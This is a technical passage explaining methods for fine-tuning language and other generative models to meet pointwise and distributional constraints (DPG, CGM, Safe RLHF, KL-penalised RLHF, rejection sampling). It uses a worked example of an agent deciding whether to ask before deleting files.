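Every proportion moved in the required direction, and one method handled pointwise and distributional constraints together. But the share of women never exceeded 38%, and a quarter of the biographies that should all have been about scientists were about other people. Khalifa and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that the mixed experiments raised each feature by just the right amount.

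Part of the shortfall may come from the first stage, because its stopping rule could accept a target with only about 40% women. But in the second experiment, science fell 20 percentage points short, which alone adds 0.04 to the squared distance. That is four times what the rule allows, so the network must have missed its target. Female scientists were also rare in the base policy. If gender and profession were independent there, only about one biography in 1,100 would be about a female scientist, or about 18 in 20,000 samples.

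To test whether noise in DPG explained the incomplete compliance, Khalifa and colleagues tried ordinary supervised training on exact samples from a target. They generated a million texts with GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", which are samples from the target because the constraint is pointwise. They held out 500 of these texts and trained on the other 4,100 or so. The network predicted the held-out texts best when only 56% of its own outputs contained the word. With further training the rate rose, but predictions of the held-out texts got worse, a sign that the network was memorising its examples. So even exact samples did not give full compliance. However, the experiment used a very small model and few training texts, so it does not show how far a larger model with more data would fall short.

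### Training on many prompts

These networks wrote freely, without a prompt. A chatbot needs a separate target for each prompt, with its own normalising constant. Korbak and colleagues extended DPG to this case in a method called conditional DPG. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, give the corresponding direction for the network's weights. For a prompt c and an output x from the network, it is the average of

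( q(x | c)/π(x | c) − 1 ) ∇ log π(x | c)

over prompts and outputs. The network serves as its own proposal here, so π appears in the denominator.

Subtracting 1 leaves the average unchanged, because the average of ∇ log π under π is zero, but it reduces the noise. When the network equals the target, every sample's factor is zero and the weights don't change. Without the subtraction, each sample would still change the weights, and these changes would cancel only on average.

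For a pointwise constraint, the constant Z for a prompt is the probability that the base policy's response to that prompt satisfies the constraint. Kruszewski and colleagues estimate Z from the responses they already sample for training, so the estimate requires no extra generation. They also keep the estimate from falling below 0.0001, because the calculation divides by it and it would otherwise be zero for any prompt with no compliant samples.

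### Two directions of approximation

A sufficiently flexible network with unlimited training would reach the same policy whether it minimised KL(q‖π) or KL(π‖q), since both are zero only when the network's policy π equals the target q. If the network cannot match q, the policy it learns depends on which divergence it minimises.

The small network π from the discussion of representable policies decides independently whether to ask and whether to log, while the target q asks without logging half the time and logs without asking the other half. Minimising KL(q‖π) makes the network ask with probability 0.50 and log with probability 0.50. It then produces both of the target's behaviours, but half of its replies do both or neither, which the operator had forbidden. Minimising KL(π‖q) gives a network that always asks and never logs, or one that always logs and never asks. Every reply then complies,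 but the network never produces the other permitted behaviour. The minimum is 0.69 nats in both cases.

The two divergences penalize different errors because each averages over a different policy. KL(q‖π) averages log(q/π) under the target, so it becomes large when the network rarely does something that the target often does. KL(π‖q) averages log(π/q) under the network, so it becomes large when the network often does something that the target rarely does, while omitting one of the target's behaviours increases it much less. Kruszewski and colleagues use the common names "mass-covering" for the first and "mode-seeking" for the second.

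In 2023 Go and colleagues generalised DPG to every f-divergence and called the method f-DPG. The network's weights still move along ∇ log π(x), but scaled by a factor that depends on f. This factor is q/π − 1 for KL(q‖π) and log(q/π) for KL(π‖q).

| How likely the output is under the target | Multiplier of ∇ log π for KL(q‖π) | Multiplier of ∇ log π for KL(π‖q) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 times as likely as under the network | 499 | 6.2 |
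| 5 times as likely | 4 | 1.6 |
| Equally likely | 0 | 0 |
| One fifth as likely | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Impossible | −1 | −∞ |

Training on KL(q‖π) can be erratic because one rare output may outweigh hundreds of others in the same batch, as the top row shows. The bottom row shows that the opposite direction, KL(π‖q), is infinite for any softmax network under an exact ban, unless the engineer caps the multiplier.

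Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences that runs from KL(q‖π) at α = 0 to KL(π‖q) at α = 1. Between these ends, each sample's multiplier is (q/π)^(1−α) − 1, apart from a constant factor. An output 500 times as likely under the target as under the policy has a multiplier of 499 at α = 0, 21 at α = 0.5 and 3.7 at α = 0.75. They cap the multiplier at 10 because training without a cap was unstable when α was 0.5 or less.

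They tested this on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every proof. The pointwise constraint was that the proof be correct, so the target was the base policy conditioned on success. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 solvable problems and tested it on 200 others. With α = 0.25 and 256 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved more problems than any other method they tried. Values of α very close to 1 gave a much better chance of success on a single attempt, comparable to reinforcement learning's, but the trained model then failed to solve, in 256 attempts, some hard problems that the base policy could occasionally solve. With α = 0.25, this happened with only three problems.

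The best value of α depends on what happens to a bad output. Proof-checking software rejects a wrong proof before anyone relies on it, so variety is worth some failures. There may be no such check on an agent that deletes files. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that weaker adherence to constraints could be more worrying when those constraints govern behaviour, and that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one base model.

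### CGM-reward and CGM-relax

Smith and colleagues propose two training methods, together called CGM ("calibrating generative models"). The methods apply to any model that can produce samples and compute their probabilities, including models of images and proteins.

*CGM-reward* begins like the method of Khalifa and colleagues, by estimating the multipliers from samples of the base policy, but then minimises the opposite divergence:

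KL(π‖q) = KL(π‖p) − average under π of λ·φ(x) + log Z.

Since log Z does not depend on the network, training can ignore it. The remaining terms are the objective of reward-based training with λ·φ(x) as the reward, except that the constraints determine the reward, so no one has to design it. In the file example, the reward is 2.20 for a reply that asks and 0 for any other, and log(π/p) is subtracted from it to give the reply's score. If the network matches the target exactly, every reply scores 0.59. Smith and colleagues subtract the average score of the other samples in the batch from each sample's score, so the weights stop changing when the network reaches this match.

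*CGM-relax* needs no multipliers and adjusts the network directly to minimise the penalised loss described earlier, which is the squared distance from the required averages plus w × KL(π‖p). At each step the computer draws a batch of M outputs from the current network, estimates both terms and their gradients, and changes the weights slightly. Squaring the distance measured in a batch overestimates the first term on average. For example, if the policy is required to ask half the time and does so, a batch of 100 replies will not usually contain exactly 50 that ask, and the squared distance will average 0.0025 even though the true distance is zero. Smith and colleagues therefore subtract the feature's variance, estimated from the batch and divided by M.

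CGM-relax never calculates multipliers, but at the minimum each feature has one, equal to 2/w times the amount by which the feature's average falls short of the requirement. In the file example with w = 0.1, the gap of 9 percentage points between the actual and required rates of asking corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.8. Smith and colleagues note that a smaller w makes the optimisation harder. In most experiments they tried several values of w and chose among the results, which multiplies the computation needed for training.

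### Tests of the two CGM methods

Smith and colleagues first tested both methods on small simulated diffusion models with a known exact solution. Diffusion models generate an output by gradually removing noise. Each output fell into one of two clusters, and the task was to halve the probability of the rarer one. With 100 outputs per training step, both methods removed about 80–90% of the error when the rarer cluster's original probability was 0.01, and about 50% when it was 0.001. At 0.001, only about one step in ten included an output from that cluster. Performance worsened at still lower probabilities.

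Both methods did better at a probability of 0.001 in the earlier experiment, where the task was to raise the rarer cluster's share to 0.8. The direction of the change probably explains much of the difference. As the network learns to produce a rare behaviour more often, it generates more examples to learn from, whereas learning to produce it less often makes examples even scarcer. This is awkward for operators, who usually want to make unwanted behaviours rarer.

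Another simulation used up to 1,000 constraints. CGM-relax still removed most of the error, but its relative entropy to the base policy was higher than necessary, and the excess grew with the number of constraints. CGM-reward began to perform poorly with far fewer constraints, because the sampled constraints usually became infeasible. CGM-relax did better even when Smith and colleagues supplied CGM-reward with the exact multipliers.

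The advantage also appeared in larger models. In the protein experiment, CGM-relax reduced the divergence between generated and natural proteins in helix and strand content nearly fivefold for Genie2 and twofold for ESM3-open. CGM-reward, with fewer constraints, reduced it twofold and 1.6-fold, respectively. In another experiment, an image model generated too many lions and too few foxes and wolves. CGM-relax cut the variation distance between its output and an equal mix of six animals by about two thirds, while CGM-reward hardly changed the proportions. With CGM-relax, however, some images blended several animals, and about 8% showed the wrong kind of animal.

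The test closest to a chatbot used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a language model with 9 billion parameters, to write short children's stories about people in particular professions. The lawyer was a woman in only 18% of the stories that began with a lawyer. Asking for both genders equally often in the prompt reduced the imbalance but left much of it. Smith and colleagues defined a feature equal to 1 for a female character, −1 for a male one and 0 if the gender was unclear, and required it to average zero for each of eight professions. They then trained a small set of 110 million added weights for 200 steps of 512 stories each, which took six hours on one graphics processor.

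They also ran the method of Khalifa and colleagues on the same task, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons available.

| Method | What training minimises | Multipliers | Imbalance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | KL(q‖π) | Estimated before training | About 81% |
| CGM-reward | KL(π‖q) | Estimated before training | Slightly more |
| CGM-relax | Squared distance from the required averages, plus w × KL(π‖p) | Not estimated | Up to 94% |

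At the same distance from the original model, the difference between the first two methods was small but statistically significant. The direction of the divergence evidently mattered little with only eight constraints and stories of at most 200 tokens. CGM-relax left less than a third as much imbalance as the older method, but it moved further from the original model. An operator would have to judge whether the better balance was worth the larger change.

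Smith and colleagues saw no loss of quality in the example stories. They report an average change in log-probability below 0.01 nats per token, even for the model that changed most. This average may hide larger changes at particular tokens, because a character's gender depends mainly on a few names and pronouns, while most other tokens in a story can stay the same. Their results on professions left out of training were mixed.

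### Adjusting the multipliers during training

A third approach, a primal-dual method, alternates between updating the multipliers and updating the network. Shervin Khalafi and colleagues applied it to diffusion models in *Composition and alignment of diffusion models using constrained learning*. According to Smith and colleagues, it handles constraints on averages, but its tests used no more than four constraints at once.

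To illustrate the alternation with the file example, suppose the network can match the tilted policy exactly for any multiplier λ, and that after each round the engineer increases λ by four times the shortfall in the rate of asking. With λ = 0 the agent asks 10% of the time, so λ rises by 4 × 0.40 to 1.6. The agent then asks 36% of the time, and λ rises to 2.18. One more round brings it to 2.197, which is ln 9 to three decimal places. The shortfall is the slope of the dual function g, so this procedure performs gradient ascent on g without first estimating g from samples of the base policy. In practice, the engineer trains the network for only a limited number of steps between changes to λ, and must choose both that number and the size of each change.

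Related papers use the same alternation with different constraints. Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro's earlier *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training* (2024) limits a model's divergence from whole distributions instead of fixing the averages of features. *Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps a model close to the original while requiring a minimum divergence from each unwanted distribution. It raises the multiplier of any requirement that the model does not yet meet. The distributions that satisfy these requirements do not generally form a convex set, so the guarantee of a unique closest policy does not apply.

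Smith and colleagues also built a variant of the primal-dual method, an augmented Lagrangian that keeps the squared penalty of CGM-relax and adds adjustable multipliers. The multipliers in effect shift the target to offset the error that a penalty alone would leave. For example, if the operator wants the agent to ask 50% of the time and w is 0.1, the penalised loss gives exactly 50% when the target is set to 61%. The augmented Lagrangian finds this shift automatically. In the simulations, it did better than CGM-relax at halving a very rare cluster, worse at raising a very rare cluster to a fixed share, and about equally well with many constraints. Smith and colleagues prefer CGM-relax because it has one fewer setting to tune.

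### Long outputs and residual error

Methods that use the ratio q/π have particular difficulty with long outputs, because small differences accumulate from token to token. Suppose that the logarithm of the ratio varies independently at each token with a standard deviation of 0.05. For an output of 40 tokens, about the length that Khalifa and colleagues used, 100 weighted samples are worth about 90 unweighted ones. At 1,000 tokens they are worth 8. At 10,000 tokens, which an agent's record of actions could easily reach, a single sample would usually carry almost all the weight. Kruszewski and colleagues, whose proofs could run to 1,024 tokens, cap the multiplier for each sample. The cap limits this noise, but the updates no longer follow the exact gradient of the divergence.

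CGM-reward avoids multiplying the gradient by such ratios because it uses their logarithms, which grow much more slowly. Like DPG, however, it gives each complete output one score and applies that score to every token. If an agent's request for confirmation depends on one early decision, training also raises the probability of every other word in the same reply. These accidental changes average out over enough samples, but longer outputs contain more of them, which makes the gradient estimate noisier.

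The *residual error* that remains after training can come from inaccurate multipliers, a penalty that is too weak, too few examples of a rare feature, or the limits of the network. For some constraints, a network of practical size may be unable to match the target exactly. The operator can measure the error in each constraint by sampling from the trained network, but identifying its cause is harder.

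For a distributional constraint, the operator can often correct the rate by setting the target a little higher or lower. The operator can't do this for a pointwise constraint, because its required average is already at the limit. The best result for a required profession in the biographies was 92.9%, for sports. An agent that obeyed "never delete silently" at that rate would still delete files without a record in about one reply in 14.

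## Updates made through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Developers often start from a reward instead of a set of required averages. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to fit a chatbot to people's preferences, they ask people which of two replies is better and train a reward model to predict the answers. They then train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model without moving far from its original policy. If r(x) is the reward for output x, they maximise

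(average of r under π) − β × KL(π‖p),

where π is the network's policy, p is the base policy and β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from p. The best policy is again an exponential tilt of p, but the operator has chosen a price instead of a rate of behaviour.

### The penalised optimum

Replacing λ·φ with r/β in the target of CGM-reward gives the tilted policy

q(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

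The identity given for CGM-reward, multiplied by β, becomes

β × KL(π‖q) = β log Z − [ (average of r under π) − β × KL(π‖p) ].

Since log Z is constant, the policy that maximises the penalised reward is q. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues prove this in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022). Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the result in 2019 without a derivation. The multiplier on the reward is 1/β.

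In the file example, suppose the reward is 1 for asking first and 0 for anything else.

| β | Multiplier, 1/β | Asks first | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.455 | 2.20 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.94 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 10 | over 0.999 | 2.30 |

An operator who wants a rate of 50% has to find β = 0.455 by calculation or trial. The right value also depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

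Rewards learned from human comparisons have a natural scale. Developers usually assume that people prefer reply x to reply y with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(y) − r(x))), so a reply that wins 90% of comparisons with another scores about 2.2 points higher. Training multiplies the odds of the better reply relative to the worse one by 9 when β = 1, and by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, when β = 0.1.

These results hold only if the objective includes the penalty. Lambert notes in lecture slides on RLHF that the equivalence does not cover all reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks the answers. The program must also compute the penalty correctly. Zhang et al., in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, found that GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, weights its KL term incorrectly when the samples come from an earlier version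 of the network.

### A weight, a limit or a level

The operator can pose the trade-off between reward and divergence in three ways:

1. Maximise the average reward minus β × KL(π‖p).
2. Maximise the average reward while keeping KL(π‖p) at or below a limit ε.
3. Minimise KL(π‖p) while holding the average reward at a level μ.

The second is the idea behind relative entropy policy search, a method for control problems that Jan Peters, Katharina Mülling and Yasemin Altün published in 2010. It limits how far the states and actions under the new policy can diverge from those in the data already collected. The algorithm calculates the multiplier on that limit, which plays the same role as β. The third is the minimum cross-entropy update.

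All three problems normally have the same family of solutions. As β falls, the average reward under q and the relative entropy KL(q‖p) both rise, so each β corresponds to one level of average reward and one limit on relative entropy. In the file example, β = 0.455, ε = 0.511 and μ = 0.50 all give the same policy. The choice of which to fix matters when the base policy differs from what the operator expected. The table applies these three settings to base policies that ask at different rates. Each cell gives the new rate of asking, with the relative entropy in brackets.

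| Base rate of asking | Weight β = 0.455 | Limit ε = 0.511 | Level μ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.16 (0.19) | 0.28 (0.51) | 0.50 (1.27) |
| 0.10 | 0.50 (0.51) | 0.50 (0.51) | 0.50 (0.51) |
| 0.40 | 0.86 (0.45) | 0.88 (0.51) | 0.50 (0.02) |

Fixing the KL penalty's weight, β, does not fix the agent's behaviour or how much the policy changes. If a developer retrains the base model and reuses the same β, the new agent may ask far more or far less often than the old one.

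The solutions can also differ. In the file example, a policy that always asks and otherwise keeps the base policy's wording has a relative entropy of 2.30 nats. Under a limit of 3 nats, many policies earn the maximum reward, because the agent can always ask and also change its wording. If the reward is the number of checks in the earlier heavy-tailed example, Z is infinite for every β, so the penalised reward has no maximum.

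With several features, adjusting β alone is not always enough to meet the constraints. For the agent to ask 50% of the time and delete silently 10% of the time, the multipliers must be 1.61 and −1.61. A reward that adds a point for asking and subtracts a point for silent deletion produces this policy at β = 0.62. If the reward subtracts two points for silent deletion, no value of β produces that policy, because changing β scales both multipliers by the same factor.

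A network's limits can also make some policies unreachable. Suppose a network can represent only three policies, which ask 10%, 50% and 100% of the time and have relative entropies of 0, 1.5 and 2.3 nats. The middle policy has a higher penalised reward than the first only if β is below 0.27, and a higher one than the third only if β is above 0.63. No weight therefore makes it the best choice, though an operator who required a rate of at least 50%, or set a limit of 2 nats, would get it.

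### Adjusting a safety multiplier during training

A developer with a general reward for helpfulness may still want to fix the level of one behaviour. The primal-dual method described earlier can do this by adjusting a multiplier during training. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a chatbot. Crowdworkers ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model r. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model c to give harmful replies a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

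Dai and colleagues first wrote the requirement as a pointwise constraint, c(x) ≤ 0 for every reply. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they bounded the average cost instead. This is a much weaker constraint, because if a fifth of replies are harmful with a cost of 4 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is still zero. They added an adjustable margin to control how often harmful replies occur, but the bound would limit that rate directly only if it applied to a yes-or-no feature.

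To adjust the multiplier, λ, *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, uses the rule

log λ_new = log λ + (step size) × λ × (average cost − bound).

Updating the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive. Because costs vary from batch to batch, the program uses a moving average.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the Safe RLHF problem with the KL penalty included. For a given λ, the solution is proportional to p(x) exp((r(x) − λc(x))/β). This is also a minimum cross-entropy update, but of p_r rather than the original policy, where p_r is the base policy tilted by the helpfulness reward alone, the policy that helpfulness training would have produced. By the identity for the penalised reward, maximising the penalised helpfulness reward under the safety constraint is the same as minimising KL(π‖p_r)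 under that constraint.

Suppose the helpfulness model in the file example gives 1 point for deleting the files, with or without logging, and β is 1. Helpfulness training alone would lower the rate of asking from 10% to 4%. To raise it to 50%, the safety constraint must multiply the odds of asking by 22.7, instead of the 9 needed without helpfulness training. The final policy asks with probability 0.50, deletes with logging with probability 0.18, deletes silently with probability 0.30 and refuses with probability 0.02. Refusals are rarer than they would be under the constraint on asking alone, because the helpfulness reward also reduces them.

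Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. On their test prompts, the share of replies that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings on the Elo scale rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which implies that the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The adjustable multiplier can't be credited with all of the improvement, because each round also added new preference data and, from the second round on, prompts from researchers who had tried to provoke harmful replies.

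A narrower test compared Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier, λ, with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final λ has the same optimum. Safe RLHF's advantage must therefore come from finding a value that the seven weights missed, or from the path training took before it stopped.

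Later methods change the constraint or how it is enforced. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the bound on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the changing multiplier.

### Finding the multiplier before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, object that alternating updates are expensive and may never settle. Each new multiplier calls for more training of a large network, and if the training is incomplete, the next multiplier comes from an inaccurate measurement. They calculate the multiplier first. If h(x) is the amount by which a reply's safety score exceeds the required average, the best value of the objective for a given λ is

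D(λ) = β × average over prompts of log( average under p of exp((r(x) + λh(x))/β) ).

The right λ minimises D over λ ≥ 0. As in Khalifa and colleagues' method, one stored set of scored replies from the base policy is enough for any λ. In the file example with no helpfulness reward and β = 1, D(λ) is the negative of the dual function g, and D again reaches its minimum at λ = ln 9.

Huang and colleagues prove that the multipliers are unique if some policy exceeds every required safety level and no safety score is a combination of the others. They also found that an earlier method mistakenly let the multiplier go below zero. A negative multiplier would make the model less safe whenever it exceeded the requirement, so the required level would become an exact target instead of a minimum.

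In their main experiment, they drew 128 replies from Alpaca-7B for each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. After finding λ, they trained the network once on pairs of replies. In each pair they labelled one reply as better, choosing at random with odds that depended on the combined score r + λg, where r is the reward score and g is the safety score. They repeated this for eight required changes in the average safety score, from −1.4 to 5.4 points, and the trained models came close to the predicted changes. The same cost model supplied the training and test scores, so the result is stronger evidence that λ was calculated correctly than that the replies were safe. In a separate evaluation with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the method gave the highest safety at any given level of helpfulness among the methods compared, including Safe RLHF.

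The estimate of λ stabilized with about 600 prompts. With fewer than 100 replies per prompt it was too high, especially for strict requirements. A small sample contains few very safe replies, so the calculation probably has to weight them more heavily to reach the required average. An operator would then get a safer model than requested and lose some helpfulness. All these experiments used one constraint. With many constraints, this method would have the same trouble that Smith and colleagues had estimating many multipliers from base samples.

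For developers who have preference data but no reward model, Huang and colleagues first train one model for helpfulness and another for safety. By the tilted formula, β log(π/p) for each trained model equals its reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so these logarithms can replace the missing reward scores. The resulting models did slightly worse than those trained with reward-model scores, mainly because the logarithms measured helpfulness and safety inaccurately.

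### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the KL term changes the problem being solved. Without it, the correct solution is to collapse onto the highest-reward outputs, even if the reward expresses human preferences perfectly and training explores every possibility. Khalifa and colleagues saw collapses of this kind in GPT-2.

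With the penalty, the optimum has the form of a Bayesian posterior. The base policy p is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the likelihood of the evidence given output x, and q is the posterior. Training approximates the posterior by minimising KL(π‖q), a technique statisticians call variational inference.

In the file example, suppose the evidence is that a reply has passed an inspector, who passes every reply that asks first and a random one in nine of the others. Of the base policy's replies, 10% ask and pass, and another 10% pass without asking. A reply that has passed therefore has a 0.50 probability of asking, the same as under the penalised optimum with β = 0.455. Halving β is like requiring replies to pass two independent inspections, which raises the probability to 0.90.

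Korbak, Perez and Buckley conclude from this that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for adjusting language models. They attribute the success of RLHF to minimising a divergence. Reward maximisation without the KL term degrades the model, whereas some methods that minimise a divergence, such as that of Khalifa and colleagues, work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. Their view also makes it possible to distinguish between defining the wrong target and failing to reach the right one.

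The Bayesian reading does not determine which target an operator should choose. In ordinary inference, the likelihood depends on how the evidence arose, but here the operator sets it by deciding how strict the imaginary inspector is. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β. The account also does not explain why the average reward in RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, as Bai and colleagues found.

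The posterior describes the policy that training would reach if run to convergence, but developers often stop earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that, in practice, explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping an unpenalised run at a chosen KL distance. A policy from a run stopped early has a definite divergence from the base policy but need not be an exponential tilt of it.

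### Reward maximisation and distribution matching

Korbak and colleagues place KL-penalised training between reward maximisation and distribution matching. They use the second term for methods, such as distributional policy gradient, that train a network to reproduce a specified target distribution. The penalised objective is written like reward maximisation, but it also has a target distribution, q. They object that the developer never chooses this target explicitly and that β is a setting "without a clear meaning".

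They go further and argue that reward maximisation cannot express a distributional constraint such as "half of the texts mention a woman", because a reward applies to one text at a time. This is true without a KL penalty but too strong with one. In the file example, a reward of 1 for each reply that asks gives a rate of exactly 50% at β = 0.455. More generally, for any target with finite multipliers λ, the reward βλ·φ(x) makes that target the penalised optimum. CGM-reward uses this reward with β = 1.

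Korbak and colleagues compared the approaches on ten tasks with the smallest GPT-2. On six pointwise constraints, the results closely resembled those of Khalifa and colleagues, and distributional policy gradient again stayed closest to the base model. They ran only that method on the other four tasks, which required specific proportions, so the experiment did not test whether a KL penalty with a well-chosen β could have met those proportions.

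They also tested the subtraction that conditional DPG uses to reduce noise. When texts had to contain "amazing", distributional policy gradient with this subtraction produced the word in 50% of texts after about a million samples in batches of 256. Without the subtraction, it never reached 50% at this batch size.

In a more recent method, *MaD-RL* (2026), the developer specifies how often each category of output should occur, and the program counts how often it currently occurs. The developer can minimise the relative entropy from the required frequencies to the actual ones by rewarding each output with the required frequency of its category divided by the current one. An agent that asks 10% of the time when 50% is required would receive a reward of 5 for asking and 0.56 for not asking. Once it asks half the time, both rewards are 1 and training no longer favours either. The operator can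 set a frequency directly, but this reward controls only how often the categories occur. To preserve the wording within each category, the developer would still need a penalty for diverging from the base policy.

### Targets with little diversity

Even perfect training can give a repetitive model if the target itself is narrow. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show how this happens by comparing two outputs under the penalised optimum:

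q(x)/q(y) = p(x)/p(y) × exp( (r(x) − r(y))/β ).

If β is small, tiny differences in reward can greatly change the relative probabilities of outputs. At β = 0.001, if one output scores 0.01 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 22,000. If the rewards are equal, however, β has no effect on the ratio. When a base policy finds one correct proof 1,000 times as often as another and both earn the same reward, the target policy does too, even if the penalty is lowered.

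Operators should respond to these two effects differently. The first removes variety that the base policy had, perhaps because of score differences that are only noise. The second preserves the base policy's preferences among equally good outputs, as a minimum cross-entropy update is meant to do, so it is a fault only if the operator wants more variety than the base policy offers.

For that case, GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward. If x and y are both good and y is more common under p, adding β log(p(y)/p(x)) to the reward of x makes them equally likely. The rarer proof would need a bonus of 0.69 at β = 0.1. According to their project page (2026), this increased diversity without lowering quality in language models and in models that design molecules. The bonus is largest for the outputs least likely under the base policy, so the method relies heavily on the reward to exclude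 garbled ones.

Several other papers blame the order of the arguments in KL(π‖p). *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that a penalty on KL(π‖p) led to a single style of solution, whereas KL(p‖π) led to several. But reversing the penalty also changes the target, which becomes

q(x) = β p(x) / (C − r(x)),

where C is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the file example with β = 0.1, the agent now asks 91% of the time instead of over 99.9%, so the other acts keep more of their probability. Equal rewards still leave the ratio of two outputs unchanged. If the operator adjusts each β until the agent asks 91% of the time, the two penalties give the same policy. Some of the reported gain in variety could therefore come from a weaker push towards the reward.

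The order also matters when a network can't match its target, because the mode-seeking effect of minimising KL(π‖q), described earlier, adds to any narrowness in the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. With these rewards, the penalised optimum approaches the base policy conditioned on being correct only as β goes to zero.

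*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the average reward itself, which the KL term only opposes. By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every output of the base policy a positive probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but a positive probability can be negligible. In the file example, the agent at β = 0.1 still deletes silently, but only about once in 4,400 replies.

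### Agents in an uncertain environment

A chatbot controls every token of its reply, but an agent's results also depend on other programs, users and chance. A *trajectory* is a full record of the agent's actions and what followed them. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the Bayesian result for trajectories, with the penalised optimum multiplying the base probability of each trajectory by exp(r/β). The agent can match this distribution only if it can change all the probabilities that the formula changes, and in a random environment some of them are outside its control.

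Suppose an agent can free disk space with a risky command or a safe one, and the base policy chooses each half the time. The risky command earns a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, with equal chances. The safe command always earns 0.6. With β = 0.1, tilting whole trajectories raises the probability of choosing the risky command to 96%, but it also raises that command's probability of success to nearly 1. In practice the command still fails half the time, so an agent that chose it 96% of the time would earn less on average than one that always used the safe command.

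The calculation has to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and change only the agent's choices. They then appear in both the new and the old trajectory distributions and cancel in the ratio, leaving the relative entropy between the agent's choices at each step. Working backwards from the end of the task, the solution is

Q(s, a) = immediate reward + average of V over the states that may follow,

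V(s) = β log Σ p(a | s) exp( Q(s, a)/β ),

π(a | s) = p(a | s) exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β ).

Here s is the current state, a is an action, and V is zero at the end of the task. This method averages over the environment's random results to get Q, then takes the exponential. Trajectory tilting averages the exponentials instead, which gives lucky results far too much weight. In the example, Q is 0.5 for the risky command and 0.6 for the safe one, so the agent now chooses the risky command 27% of the time. If each action has only one possible result, as when a model adds a token to its own text, the two methods give the same policy.

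The minimum cross-entropy method can account for fixed dynamics by adding constraints that require each next state to occur with its true conditional probability given the history and action. Any mixture of trajectory distributions that satisfy these constraints also satisfies them, so the constraint set remains convex and has at most one closest distribution. But the update is generally no longer a simple tilt by the operator's features, because the added constraints have their own multipliers.

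The difference is greatest for prohibitions. Suppose a command destroys data with probability 0.01, the base policy runs it half the time, and the operator requires that the agent never destroy data. Conditioning trajectories on no data loss lowers the probability of running the command only from 50% to 49.7%, because no data is lost in 99% of the trajectories that include it. An agent that followed this policy would still destroy data about once in 200 tasks. With the dynamics held fixed, the agent can meet the constraint only by never running the command.

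## Enforcing a constraint while outputs are being sampled

None of the training methods guarantees that every reply obeys a prohibition, so an operator who needs that guarantee has to check outputs as the model generates them. Some ways of checking reproduce the minimum cross-entropy update exactly but need a lot of computation. Faster ones change the policy more than necessary.

### Rejection sampling

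In *rejection sampling*, the computer draws a complete output from the base policy, discards it if it breaks the constraint, and repeats until an output passes. For a pointwise constraint, the accepted outputs exactly follow the base policy's distribution conditioned on satisfying the constraint, which is the minimum cross-entropy update.

If the base policy complies with probability Z, one accepted output takes 1/Z draws on average. Enforcing "never delete silently" in the file example takes two draws on average. If Z were 0.001, the average would be 1,000, and one request in 20 would take more than 3,000 draws.

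Compliance can be that rare when a text must follow a strict format. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter language model to write test files for the database program SQLite. The files had to follow a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid, and only 2 of 500 samples did.

Rejection also requires that the output can still be discarded. Rejecting a text wastes only computation, but an agent cannot undo a delete command it has already run, so the check must come before the command runs.

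### Masking forbidden tokens

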